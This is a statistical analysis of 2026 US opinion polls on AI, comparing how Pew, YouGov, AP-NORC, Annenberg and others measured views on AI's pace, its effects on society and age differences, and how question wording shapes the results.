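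Opinion may still have changed. The second question named only the two extremes, and it followed one about whether AI thinks better or worse than humans. Either the wording or the order could have affected the answers. To isolate the effect of "Don't know", YouGov would have to offer it to a random half of a single sample.

A Pew Research Center survey provides a check on the 70% figure. In February, Pew asked 5,119 adults on its probability-based panel whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, with "Not sure" as a fourth option. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% said too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, while 16% weren't sure. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% (63 out of 84) said too quickly.

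If Pew's unsure respondents had split in the same proportions as YouGov's (6 to 5 to 1), the result would have been 71% too fast, 26% about right and 3% too slow, almost exactly what YouGov found in May. The agreement is partly luck, given the margins of error, but it makes a real surge of worry between February and May unlikely.

| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
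| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, 17 to 23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| Economist/YouGov, 9 to 11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | Not offered | 71% |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May to 1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, 24 to 28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | About 1% gave no opinion | 65% |

### Why AP-NORC's 64% is a different result

The last row comes from a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, which questioned 2,140 adults from NORC's probability-based panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the margin of error as 2.9 points. AP-NORC's 64% is close to Pew's 63% and YouGov's 65%, but its three answers add up to 99%, so almost everyone chose one of them.

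AP-NORC probably didn't list "not sure" among the answers. In an earlier poll on foreign relations, AP-NORC (2026) counted "don't know" separately from skipped questions, and the two together came to about 3% at most on the questions about Canada and Russia. Shares that low are typical when respondents have to volunteer that they don't know.

The right comparison for AP-NORC's result is therefore the 71% from May, when respondents also had to choose. The seven-point difference is larger than sampling error would usually produce, since its margin of error is about four points.

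Republicans account for most of the gap. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats said AI is developing too quickly, almost the same as YouGov's 77% in May, but only 54% of Republicans did, compared with YouGov's 68%. AP-NORC may have counted independents who lean towards a party as members of it, but that wouldn't explain the gap, because independents and Republicans gave nearly the same answers in YouGov's May poll.

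Republican opinion may have changed over the summer. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press report on the AP-NORC poll, reports that by the time of the poll, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and President Trump was opposing one because of competition with China. Some Republicans may have adopted Trump's position.

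The wording could also be responsible. Labow describes the result as being about AI technology "in the U.S.", a phrase that YouGov and Pew didn't use. If the question included that phrase, it may have reminded people of the race with China, which Republicans are more likely than Democrats to consider important. That might also explain why 8% said "too slowly", four times the share in Pew's poll. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 2 in 10 registered voters chose rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China over a careful approach (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The published figures are consistent with either explanation or both.

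### What do people mean by "too fast"?

YouGov and Pew didn't ask people who said "too fast" what they wanted to slow down, or what the pace was too fast for. They might have been thinking of new laws, the job market, schools or their own ability to keep up. Laws are a plausible answer because 67% of adults in Pew's February survey had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively.

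Being surprised by the pace is also different from objecting to it. In March, Quinnipiac University found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, but some of them may have been pleased. People can also worry about AI without minding how fast it develops. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from New Mexico whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, expected AI to make people lazy and less connected to each other, but added that "the speed doesn't really bother me".

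People also disagree on what "AI" refers to. When Pew asked respondents which type of AI came to mind first, the most common answers were chatbots (29%), robots and science fiction (8%), and images and videos (7%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves and which AI companies are now competing to build. Many respondents who said AI is advancing too quickly may have meant that chatbots and fake videos are spreading too quickly, not that laboratories should do less research.

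Fox News asked about the use of AI rather than its advance. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) reported in early February that six in ten voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly and one in three thought the pace was about right. The "about right" share is well above Pew's 19% from the same month, though Fox surveyed only voters and may not have offered "not sure" as an answer.

### Do they want AI to stop?

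Most Americans apparently don't think AI is moving too fast. A September CBS News poll, reported in *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans want to slow the development of AI but not stop it. Similarly, in YouGov's spring survey of feelings about advances in AI, the most popular word was "cautious" at 54%, ahead of "concerned" at 47% and "skeptical" at 38%.

The second Economist/YouGov poll shows that many people who think AI is advancing too quickly also expect it to make new things possible. YouGov asked respondents whether they agreed with a remark by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, without telling them who had said it. The remark was that AI will open up ways of doing things that nobody can yet imagine, and 65% agreed. Since 65% also said AI is advancing too quickly, at least 30% of adults must have given both answers. That is nearly half of those who said "too quickly",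 and the true overlap is probably larger. Agreeing with the remark doesn't necessarily mean welcoming AI, because new ways of doing things could be bad.

People who support slowing AI down can also support a temporary halt, depending on the question. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. More than a third must have supported both, which means many people don't see slowing and pausing as competing policies. Respondents could also assume that a pause "until safe" would be short.

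Support for a slowdown also predates 2026. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that favours regulation, cites an August 2023 YouGov poll in which 72% of voters preferred slowing down the development of AI, and a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% of Americans agreed that development needs to slow down. The questions and samples differ too much to show a decline, but the 2023 result suggests that the 71% was not a sudden reaction to events in spring 2026.

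### Which dangers do they have in mind?

Few people who say "too fast" seem to be thinking of human extinction. In the second Economist/YouGov poll, only 22% agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Even if all of them also said AI is advancing too quickly, they would be only about a third of those who gave that answer. Less extreme fears about control are much more common. In the CBS News poll, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

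Worry about jobs may also explain why many Americans think AI is moving too fast. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI to prepare assignments, was more worried about children and privacy, and wanted regulation.

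But worry about jobs doesn't always go with worry about pace. In YouGov's May poll, adults under 30 were more likely than older people to fear that AI would replace jobs their families depend on, yet less likely to say AI was moving too fast.

Opinions also depend on what AI is used for. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 57% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years and 16% a negative one. For personal privacy and data security, the figures were 6% and 69%. Someone who holds both majority views might want medical AI to move faster and data collection to move slower, but would have to give one answer about the pace of AI as a whole.

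Majorities in most of these surveys support regulation. Annenberg found in June and July that 68% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes an August survey in which 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Strict rules could slow AI down, but someone could also support them to make AI safer at its current pace.

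Data centres are one part of AI's growth that many people do want to limit, at least near their homes. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% in Annenberg's February and March survey to 61% in its next one, in June and July. Most of the same people took part both times, so a different mix of respondents can't explain the rise. Over the same months, the shares who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and who expected AI to be bad for the country barely changed.

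## Do most Americans have a negative view of AI?

By most measures, fewer than half of Americans have a negative view of AI. In 2026, pollsters who asked about AI's effect on society or the country usually found that 39% to 47% of adults expected it to be negative, well above the share who expected it to be positive. On a few questions, the negative share was just above 50%, and Axios' figure probably came from one of them.

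### Did negative views rise from 34% to over 50%?

Axios attributed this rise to "other YouGov polling" and dated the 34% to three years earlier. No YouGov question is known to have produced both figures, so the source remains unidentified. The closest matches, 34% in December 2024 and 51% in May 2026, come from different questions.

YouGov asked one question near the start and the end of the three years. YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023) asked 1,000 adult citizens in August 2023 what effects AI would have on society. The five answers ran from "entirely positive" to "entirely negative", with an equal mix in the middle. One of the two negative answers was chosen by 37%, one of the positive ones by 20% and the middle by 27%. In early March 2026, apparently with the same answers, YouGov found 47% negative, 16% positive and 27% in the middle.

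The negative share rose by ten points in just over two and a half years, compared with at least 16 points in Axios' version. The margin of error on the change is about five points, if the March sample was the usual size. Some of the increase came from people forming an opinion, since the share who were unsure fell from 15% to about 10%. Among those who gave a view, the negative share rose from 44% to 52%.

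Starting from December 2024 makes the rise look steeper, because opinion of AI was unusually good that month. By then, YouGov was using a different set of answers, from "very positive" to "very negative" with "neither" in the middle. According to YouGov (2025), 35% expected positive effects that December, about as many as expected negative ones. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) found that only 29% expected positive effects in March 2024, while 18% said neither. The other 53% were negative or unsure, so negative views were more common in March than in December unless about a fifth of respondents were unsure.

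Two probability-based surveys found no rise over three years. Concern among all adults in Pew's polls was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, and the "more harm than good" share in Gallup's survey with Bentley University went from 40% to 39%. Pew's result might be consistent with YouGov's if people were already worried in 2023 but didn't yet expect AI's overall effects to be bad. That wouldn't explain Gallup's result, because its question is close to YouGov's. A lasting rise in negative views among adults of all ages since 2023 is therefore much less certain than Axios implied.

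### How the question changes the answer

The table compares questions from 2026 about society, the country and the economy. The Pew Research Center figures are from *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026), which covers the February survey that included Pew's question about pace. The April figures are from YouGov's *AI* (2026), and the February result on the economy is from YouGov (2026).

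| Poll (2026) | Effect on | Negative | Positive | Middle answer | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center, 17 to 23 February | Society, next 20 years | 40% | 16% | 31% (equally both) | 13% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 17 February to 20 March | The US, next 10 years | 42% | 17% | 32% (equal) | 9% |
| YouGov, early March | Society | 47% | 16% | 27% (equally both) | About 10% |
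| YouGov, 31 March to 2 April | Society | 46% | 31% | 17% (neither) | 8% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 9 to 11 May | Society, long term | 51% (pessimistic) | 25% (optimistic) | Not offered | 24% |
| YouGov, 13 to 16 February | The economy | 45% | 16% | 24% (equally both) | About 15% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 17 February to 20 March | The economy, next 10 years | 38% | 19% | 26% (equal) | 17% |

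Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row, by between 1.5 to 1 and almost 3 to 1. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, also found more negative than positive answers in five surveys, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, Annenberg and Ipsos. Roser left out opt-in polls such as YouGov's because they can be badly biased. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked its own panel. Roser's result doesn't depend on YouGov, so the way YouGov recruits people is unlikely to explain why negative answers outnumber positive ones.

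There is less agreement on whether a majority is negative. In the table, only the May question has a negative share above half, and its margin of error of 3.5 points means the true figure could easily be 48%. Respondents probably answered it after three other questions about AI, including one on losing jobs to it, which might have made them more pessimistic. YouGov found that 59% of Democrats were pessimistic, compared with 46% of Republicans.

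The May question had no middle answer, but this does not seem to have pushed undecided people mainly towards pessimism. Compared with early March, when 27% chose "equally positive and negative", the positive share was nine points higher in May and the negative share only four points higher. YouGov's April survey shows a similar pattern. Fewer people chose its middle answer, "neither positive nor negative", than had chosen "equally" four weeks earlier. The positive share was almost twice as large as in March, while the negative share hardly differed.

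A likely explanation is that many people who are mildly hopeful about AI also see serious drawbacks. They say its effects will be equally good and bad if a poll offers that answer, and otherwise call the effects "somewhat positive" or describe themselves as optimistic. People with a negative view seem less likely to choose the middle answer. If so, polls that offer "equally" make AI look less popular than it is, though they don't inflate the negative share. The wording of the other answers could also contribute, because "more positive than negative" is a stronger claim than "somewhat positive".

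Other changes in wording do affect the negative share. In late June 2025, YouGov found that 47% expected AI's effects on society to be negative. In mid-August, it asked people to compare AI's benefits for society with its drawbacks, and 36% said the drawbacks were greater. The positive share was about a quarter both times. A real 11-point fall in seven weeks, followed by a return to 47% the next March, would be possible but surprising. Mentioning benefits may have led some people to give AI more credit, and 19% said they didn't know.

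The negative share is higher when the question is about feelings instead of effects. Roser reports that in Pew's June survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, although 37% chose the middle answer. The 52% is 12 points higher than the share who told Pew in February that AI would be bad for society. The two results are compatible, because people can be more concerned than excited about AI and still expect it to turn out reasonably well.

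Whether a poll asks about the next ten years or the next 20 seems to make little difference. Pew asked about the next 20 years and Annenberg asked a similar question about the next ten in overlapping weeks, and the share choosing each answer differed by no more than four points. A somewhat higher share answered negatively to YouGov's March question, which gave no time horizon, but YouGov also used a different panel and different answer options. Testing this properly would require asking the same people about both next year and 2046.

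Americans view AI's effect on the economy much as they view its effect on society. On YouGov's "equally" scale, the two results differ by only a few points, and YouGov found no significant change in views of AI's economic effect between September 2025 and February 2026. In Annenberg's survey, people were less negative about AI's effect on the economy than about its effect on the country as a whole, mainly because more of them were unsure.

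More specific questions produce much larger differences. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about 13 areas across its two 2026 surveys, and in all but medical research, more people expected AI to do harm than good. But more than half expected harm in only four areas: privacy (69%), children's safety online (61%), jobs (58%) and the accuracy of online news and information (51%). For government services, 31% expected harm and 24% expected good.

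Annenberg interviewed most of its respondents twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers about AI's effect on the US was 0.64, where 1 would mean the answers lined up perfectly. Overall opinion barely changed, with 39% negative and 18% positive in June and July, but many individuals must have changed their answers. Their views are loosely held, so it isn't surprising that question wording makes a difference.

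Strongly negative views are even less common, though they outnumber strongly positive ones. In YouGov's April survey, 24% expected AI to have very negative effects on society and 8% expected very positive ones. In Annenberg's spring survey, 22% expected very negative effects on the country and 7% expected very positive ones. In an October Ipsos poll cited by Roser, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

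### Why people are less negative about their own lives

In the Economist/YouGov poll of 29 May to 1 June, 37% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on them personally and 35% expected a negative one. The margin of error on that two-point gap is about six points, so this was effectively a tie. But 41% expected AI to have a negative effect on the economy, and only 17% expected a positive one. YouGov explained the contrast by saying that Americans tend to be more positive about their own lives than about other people's, a pattern it has found on many topics.

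That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the two questions used different scales. The economy question offered answers like "more positive than negative", while the personal one offered answers like "somewhat positive". In the spring, switching between scales like these alone changed the share of positive answers about society from 16% to 31%, so the difference in scales could account for much of the 20-point gap here.

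YouGov's April survey allows a cleaner comparison because both questions had the same answers. The positive share was 31% for both society and people's own lives, while the negative share was 46% for society and 28% for their own lives. When asked about their own lives, more people chose "neither" (28%, compared with 17% for society) or weren't sure (12%, compared with 8%). So people were no more hopeful for themselves than for society, but they were more likely to think that AI would make no great difference to them.

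Their answers about the size of AI's effects support this reading. In the same survey, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. Similarly, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but among people who had a job, 41% expected fewer jobs in their own industry, and 36% were very or somewhat concerned about losing their own job or having their hours or pay cut. Wishful thinking may explain some of this gap, but not all of it, because about a fifth of the respondents were retired and can reasonably expect AI to eliminate other people's jobs without having one to lose themselves.

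Concern for other people also shows up in YouGov's May poll. Among adults who weren't worried at all about AI replacing jobs they and their families depend on, 35% were still pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, compared with 74% of those who were very worried.

Other pollsters found people less positive about their own lives than YouGov did:

| Poll (2026) | Negative | Positive | Middle answer | Not sure | Negative, among those who took a side |
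| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center, February | 31% | 23% | 27% | 19% | 57% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | 55% | 34% | None | 11% | 62% |
| YouGov, April | 28% | 31% | 28% | 12% | 47% |
| YouGov, 29 May to 1 June | 35% | 37% | 28% for all other answers | (included in the middle column) | 49% |

Quinnipiac's 55% is the largest negative share in any of these general questions, even though it concerns people's own lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) correctly described the result as personal, but someone who saw only the number could mistake it for a judgement about society.

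Quinnipiac's negative figure is higher only partly because the poll offered no middle answer, since the negative share is also higher than YouGov's among people who took a side. The samples may differ too, because people on YouGov's opt-in panel may find AI more useful than most people do. But on society, YouGov's panel members were no more positive than Pew's or Annenberg's respondents when offered a similar middle answer, and if anything were more negative. So the evidence for a near tie on people's own lives comes only from YouGov. In Pew's survey, the negative side led on that question by eight points, about a third of its lead on society.

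### Does using AI go with a better opinion of it?

In YouGov's early March poll, regular AI users were the only group in which more people expected AI to have positive effects on society (39%) than negative ones (26%). They made up 22% of adults. Among people who had used AI but didn't use it regularly, 51% expected negative effects and 14% expected positive ones. About 60% of those who had never used it expected negative effects. Part of this difference must arise because people who dislike AI avoid it, so these figures don't show that using AI would change their minds.

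Annenberg found less enthusiasm among frequent users, defined as people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month. In the spring, 34% of them expected AI to be bad for the country and 23% expected it to be good. By summer, 29% held each view. Annenberg's group made up nearly two fifths of adults in the spring, a larger share than YouGov's, so it probably included more people who use AI without liking it much.

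Frequent users can also become more negative. In YouGov polls, the share of people using AI at least weekly who expected it to have negative effects on society rose from 17% in March 2025 to 27% that June. The change is only slightly larger than sampling error could produce in groups of that size. Weekly users also grew from 28% to 32% of adults, so some of the new ones may already have had doubts about AI before they began using it that often.

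## Are young Americans more negative about AI than older ones?

On balance, young Americans are more negative about AI than older ones. Adults under 30 are more likely than older people to expect AI to harm society, and they are somewhat more worried about their own work. But most polls don't show them objecting more than older people to the pace of AI, and in YouGov's polls they object less.

Two polls from early 2026 seem to disagree on whether young Americans are more negative about AI than older ones. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 9 to 11 May, 64% of adults under 30 said AI was moving too fast, compared with 79% of those aged 65 and over. YouGov also found that 33% of under-30s were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, the highest share in any age group, while the lowest was 19%, among people aged 45 to 64. But in Pew Research Center's February survey, under-30s were the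 age group most likely to say AI would be bad for society.

YouGov's results for young adults were mixed even within the May poll. Of them, 60% were very or somewhat worried about AI replacing jobs they and their families depend on, compared with 51% of all adults. But 45% thought AI was likely to create economic gains that benefit everyone, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over. Since 60% and 45% add up to more than 100%, at least a few young adults must have held both views.

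### What Pew found in each age group

Gottfried and colleagues used responses from 5,119 members of Pew's panel, out of 5,854 contacted. Most answered online, and 189 answered by phone. Pew paid participants between $5 and $15, with more for groups that are harder to reach. When Pew recruits panel members by post, it asks the adult in each household with the next birthday to join, so the most eager person can't just volunteer.

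Only 12% of the people Pew originally approached answered the recruitment survey. Of those invited to join the panel, 74% agreed, and 40% of those who joined were still active in February. Of the members Pew contacted for the poll, 87% took part. Multiplying the four rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%. Pew tries to correct for this by weighting on characteristics such as age, education, party, internet use and volunteering, but people who stay on a panel could still differ from everyone else in their views on AI.

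| Pew, February 2026 | 18 to 29 | 30 to 49 | 50 to 64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 723 | 1,774 | 1,323 | 1,290 |
| Margin of error (points) | ±4.3 | ±2.6 | ±2.9 | ±3.0 |
| Effect on society: negative | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| Effect on society: positive | 14% | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| Effect on society: equally both | 30% | 32% | 31% | 29% |
| Effect on society: not sure | 8% | 12% | 12% | 21% |
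| Effect on them personally: negative | 37% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| Effect on them personally: positive | 20% | 26% | 24% | 17% |
| Effect on them personally: equally both | 30% | 26% | 28% | 23% |
| Effect on them personally: not sure | 12% | 17% | 19% | 29% |
| Have heard a lot about AI | 61% | 52% | 43% | 36% |
| Use chatbots | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |

Under-30s were nine points more negative about AI's effect on society than people aged 30 to 49. The margin of error on that difference is about five points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in the share who were positive are too small to mean much.

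Many older people have no firm view of AI, which explains part of the gap between the youngest and oldest adults. Among those who gave an opinion about AI's effect on society, 52% of under-30s were negative, compared with 44% in each of the three older groups, so negativity doesn't rise steadily from old to young.

Among those with an opinion about how AI will affect their own lives, however, 43% of under-30s and 41% of people aged 65 and over expected the effect to be bad, compared with 35% to 37% of the two groups in between. Young adults are therefore not clearly more negative than the oldest on this question, but they are more likely to have an opinion.

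Age made almost no difference on pace. The share saying AI is advancing too quickly was between 61% and 65% in every age group.

Unfamiliarity doesn't explain young adults' negativity about AI. About three in ten were extremely or very confident using chatbots, compared with 6% of people aged 65 and over. One in five had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, about twice the share among people in their thirties and forties. But under-30s were almost evenly split on whether chatbots help their creativity (25%) or hurt it (20%), while older groups leaned towards "help".

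Differences in party and race don't seem to explain the gap either. Democrats were only six points more negative than Republicans about AI's effect on society, so even a large difference in party loyalty between young and old would account for a point or two of the nine-point age gap. White adults were more negative (43%) than Hispanic (36%), Black (35%) or Asian adults (24%), and young adults are less likely than older ones to be white, so the gap might be slightly wider if the age groups had the same racial mix.

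### Does the answer depend on the question?

It largely does, as the next table shows. The oldest group is people aged 65 and over, except in the Axios Harris poll, which compares generations.

| Poll (2026) | Negative answer | Under 30 | Oldest group | All adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, February | AI will be bad for society | 48% | 35% | 40% |
| Pew, February | AI will be bad for them personally | 37% | 28% | 31% |
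| Pew, February | AI is advancing too quickly | 61% to 65% | 61% to 65% | 63% |
| Pew, June | More concerned than excited | 55% | 59% | 52% |
| Pew, June | AI will reduce jobs over 20 years | 73% | 63% | 71% |
| Economist/YouGov, May | AI is moving too fast | 64% | 79% | 71% |
| Economist/YouGov, May | Worried about AI replacing jobs they depend on | 60% | Not given | 51% |
| Axios Harris, May | AI will harm job opportunities and wages for people like them | 42% (Gen Z) | 37% (baby boomers) | Not given |

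Pew's June survey found a different age pattern from its February one, though both used the same panel. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that 55% of under-30s were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% of those aged 30 to 49, 47% of those aged 50 to 64, and 59% of those aged 65 and over. Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 3,488 adults in June, so if the mix of ages was similar to February's, the margin of error for under-30s is about five points, which is too wide to tell them apart from the oldest group.

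Differences between the questions may explain why older people were the least negative about society in the February survey but the most concerned in the June one. The February question offered "not sure", which many of them chose, and the June question didn't. The June question was also about the growing use of AI in daily life. Someone who finds chatbots in banking and shopping confusing could be concerned about that without having a view on where society will be in 2046.

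On jobs, the clearest division is between people aged 65 and over and everyone younger. In Pew's June survey, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs was only two points above the average for all adults. The figure for people aged 65 and over was low enough to imply that roughly 73% of those aged 30 to 64 also expected fewer jobs, about the same share as under-30s. Quinnipiac University's March poll did find a difference among people of working age. Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation, with 81% expecting fewer jobs, compared with 70% of all adults.

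Axios reported that 42% of Gen Z in the Axios Harris poll, published on 19 May, said AI would harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, compared with 33% of millennials (born from 1981 to 1996), 39% of Gen X (1965 to 1980) and 37% of baby boomers (1946 to 1964). Gen Z was the most negative, but Gen X came close, and millennials, the generation nearest to Gen Z in age, were the least negative.

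Axios gave no sample size or margin of error with these figures. If Harris interviewed 2,000 people, 500 from each of four generations, the margin on a difference between two generations would be at least six points, and more after weighting. Only the nine-point gap between Gen Z and millennials would then be clearly larger than chance. Harris also describes precision differently from Gallup and Pew. For another of its polls, described in Just Capital's *Does Gen Z Feel Ready To Thrive In an AI-Powered Economy?* (2026), Harris used a Bayesian credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability if the pollster's statistical model is right. That assumption is far from certain for an online poll without random selection.

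### Why YouGov found older people more worried about pace

YouGov's age gap on the pace of AI is probably not due to chance. The weighted sample has only about 310 people under 30, so the 15-point difference between them and people aged 65 and over has a margin of error of nine to ten points. The 14-point difference in optimism between under-30s and people aged 45 to 64 has a margin of about nine points. Both differences exceed their margins, but each compares the highest result among four age groups with the lowest, which tends to exaggerate a gap.

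The Economist/YouGov poll three weeks later showed the same pattern in a second sample. Among adults under 45, 28% thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older adults.

The missing "not sure" option may explain part of the gap in the May poll. In Pew's February survey, between 20% and 30% of people aged 65 and over were unsure about AI's impact, compared with about 10% of under-30s. If 63% of each group thought AI was moving "too quickly", 25% of the oldest and 10% of the youngest were unsure about its pace, and half of the unsure would pick "too quickly" when forced to choose, the results would be about 75% for the oldest and 68% for the youngest. That difference is roughly half of the gap YouGov found. The missing option can't explain the whole gap, because younger adults were also more likely to say "about the right pace" in the second poll, which did offer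 "don't know".

Young adults could also look more optimistic than they are if older people are less likely to have firm views. In the May poll, 24% of all respondents weren't sure whether they were optimistic or pessimistic. If only 15% of under-30s were unsure, for example, 52% of them would be pessimistic, about the same as the 51% among all adults. An age group can therefore have the highest share of optimists without having the lowest share of pessimists. YouGov says pessimists substantially outnumbered optimists in every age group.

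By September the age pattern may have reversed, with younger adults more likely than older ones to say AI is moving too fast. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a republished Associated Press report on the AP-NORC poll, says people under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 or over. It gives no percentages for either group, but the comparison directly follows the party results on pace, so it presumably refers to the share saying "too fast". Falling concern among Republicans could have contributed, since older adults are more likely to be Republican, but probably by only a few points. The other obvious explanation is that AP-NORC, like Pew, uses a probability-based panel.

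### Can opt-in polls be trusted on young adults?

Opt-in polls of young adults deserve more caution than other polls. Roser cites a 17-point gap in this age group between an opt-in poll and Pew's panel on the Holocaust question, which is far too large to be sampling error. Some people who take online surveys for money probably answer carelessly or lie about their age, and weighting can't correct for that. If a 50-year-old claims to be 22, the pollster counts the answers as a 22-year-old's.

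But random clicking can't explain YouGov's result on pace. Among under-30s, 64% said "too fast" and 33% "the right pace", which leaves about 3% for "too slowly". People who click at random would choose each answer equally often. So even if everyone who said "too slowly" was doing this, random clickers would be only about 9% of the group. Leaving them out would raise the "too fast" share from 64% to 67%, still far below the 79% among people aged 65 and over.

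People who always choose the agreeable answer would distort the results more. Suppose one in ten of YouGov's under-30s did that, choosing "right pace", "optimistic" and "not worried at all". Among the rest, 71% would say AI is moving too fast and 26% would be optimistic, almost exactly the figures for all adults. The share worried about jobs would be 67% instead of 60%. The one-in-ten figure is hypothetical, but the Holocaust example suggests it isn't absurd, and removing such respondents would bring YouGov's results for young adults closer to Pew's.

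YouGov tries to remove bad answers. In the May Economist/YouGov poll, 1,953 people started the survey and 181 gave up partway, according to its methodology. YouGov then removed 22 people for finishing in under five minutes, 5 for failing attention checks and 135 in other quality control, or 9% of those who finished. Pew removed seven people, or about 0.1%, for leaving too many questions blank or always choosing the first or last answer. The criteria differ, so the rates don't measure how many bad answers each panel attracts, but they show that YouGov relies much more than Pew on catching bad answers afterwards.

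YouGov (2026) says it also models its sample on people drawn at random from the 2019 American Community Survey, a large government survey, within groups defined by age, sex, race, education and other characteristics. That should produce a realistic mix of young adults, though the survey data are seven years old and YouGov can't tell from this method whether they answer honestly.

YouGov's and Pew's results differ more for older people than for the young, so unreliable answers from the young may not be the main reason the two pollsters disagree. YouGov's April survey asked about AI's effects on society, much as Pew had in February. In that survey, 44% of under-30s gave a negative answer, compared with 48% in Pew's, a difference well within the margin of error. If under-30s are a fifth of adults, about 46% of those aged 30 and over were negative in YouGov's survey and 38% in Pew's. The answer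 options weren't the same, and Pew's older respondents were often unsure. YouGov's poll is also entirely online, so it misses older people who don't use the internet, while Pew can reach some of them by phone.

Pew's evidence is still the better guide to whether young adults are more negative about AI's effect on society. Pew interviewed more than twice as many of them as either YouGov poll did, and it didn't let respondents sign themselves up.

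### Is it their age or their generation?

Young adults could be more negative about AI because of their stage of life (an age effect) or because of when they were born (a generation effect). People looking for a first job have more to fear from automation than people with secure careers, but they may worry less as they get established. A generation effect lasts as people age, so if growing up with social media made Gen Z distrust technology companies, its members may still distrust them at 50.

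In Pew's surveys, under-30s were six points less concerned about AI than adults as a whole in 2021, but three points more concerned in 2026. A fixed effect of age or generation doesn't explain this change well. If being young had a stable effect, the gap would have been similar in both years. The change also wasn't simply a new generation replacing a less concerned one, because people aged 18 to 24 in 2021 were 23 to 29 in 2026 and still in the group.

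The share of 18-to-29-year-olds who told Gallup and Bentley University that AI does more harm than good rose by 11 points between 2025 and 2026. Each year, one of the group's twelve birth years leaves and another joins, which can change the result by at most about eight points, even if everyone leaving gives one answer and everyone joining gives another. So unless sampling error inflated the rise, some of the same people must have changed their minds.

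The evidence suggests a period effect (a change that affects people of all ages at a particular time) that was stronger among young adults. For example, the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 12 points between 2024 and June 2026, compared with seven points among all adults and five among people aged 65 and over. It is unclear whether young adults reacted more strongly because of their stage of life or their generation.

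Surveys in the 2030s could help to answer that. If Gen Z is still unusually negative about AI in its thirties and the next group of young adults isn't, that would point to a generation effect. If Gen Z's opinion improves as its members settle into careers, and the new under-30s become the most negative group, age is the better explanation. Researchers would still have to make some assumptions, because age is the survey year minus the birth year, so no data can vary one of the three while holding the other two fixed.

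Interviewing the same people repeatedly would show whose views change and when. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) does this and publishes its results by age, but its summer survey had only 1,320 respondents. If a fifth were under 30, the margin of error for that group would be nearly eight points. Annenberg's two rounds were also just months apart, too short a time for many people to enter a new stage of life.

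A quicker test would compare people by job security as well as age. If 27-year-olds with secure jobs were no more negative than 45-year-olds with secure jobs, career concerns would probably explain the age gap. That test would need a much larger sample of young adults than the 723 Pew surveyed.

### Differences within Gen Z

Gallup's survey suggests that older members of Gen Z are angrier and more anxious about AI than teenagers are. A poll of people aged 14 to 29 can therefore make Gen Z look less negative than a poll of adults under 30 would, even if the question is the same.

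Young women are probably more negative than young men, but the published results for adults don't show it directly. Among adults of all ages in Pew's February survey, 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to be bad for society, and 68% of women and 58% of men said it was advancing too quickly. The difference was larger on personal benefits, which 17% of women and 29% of men expected. Gottfried and colleagues note a similar pattern in surveys of teenagers, so it would be surprising if it disappeared among people in their twenties.

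If the seven-point gap between women and men on AI's effect on society also holds among under-30s, about 52% of young women and 45% of young men expect AI to be bad for society. Pew's sample of 723 young adults is too small to confirm this. If half of them were women, the margin of error would be about six points for each sex and almost nine points for the difference between them.

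## What worries young Americans about AI, and why do they keep using it?

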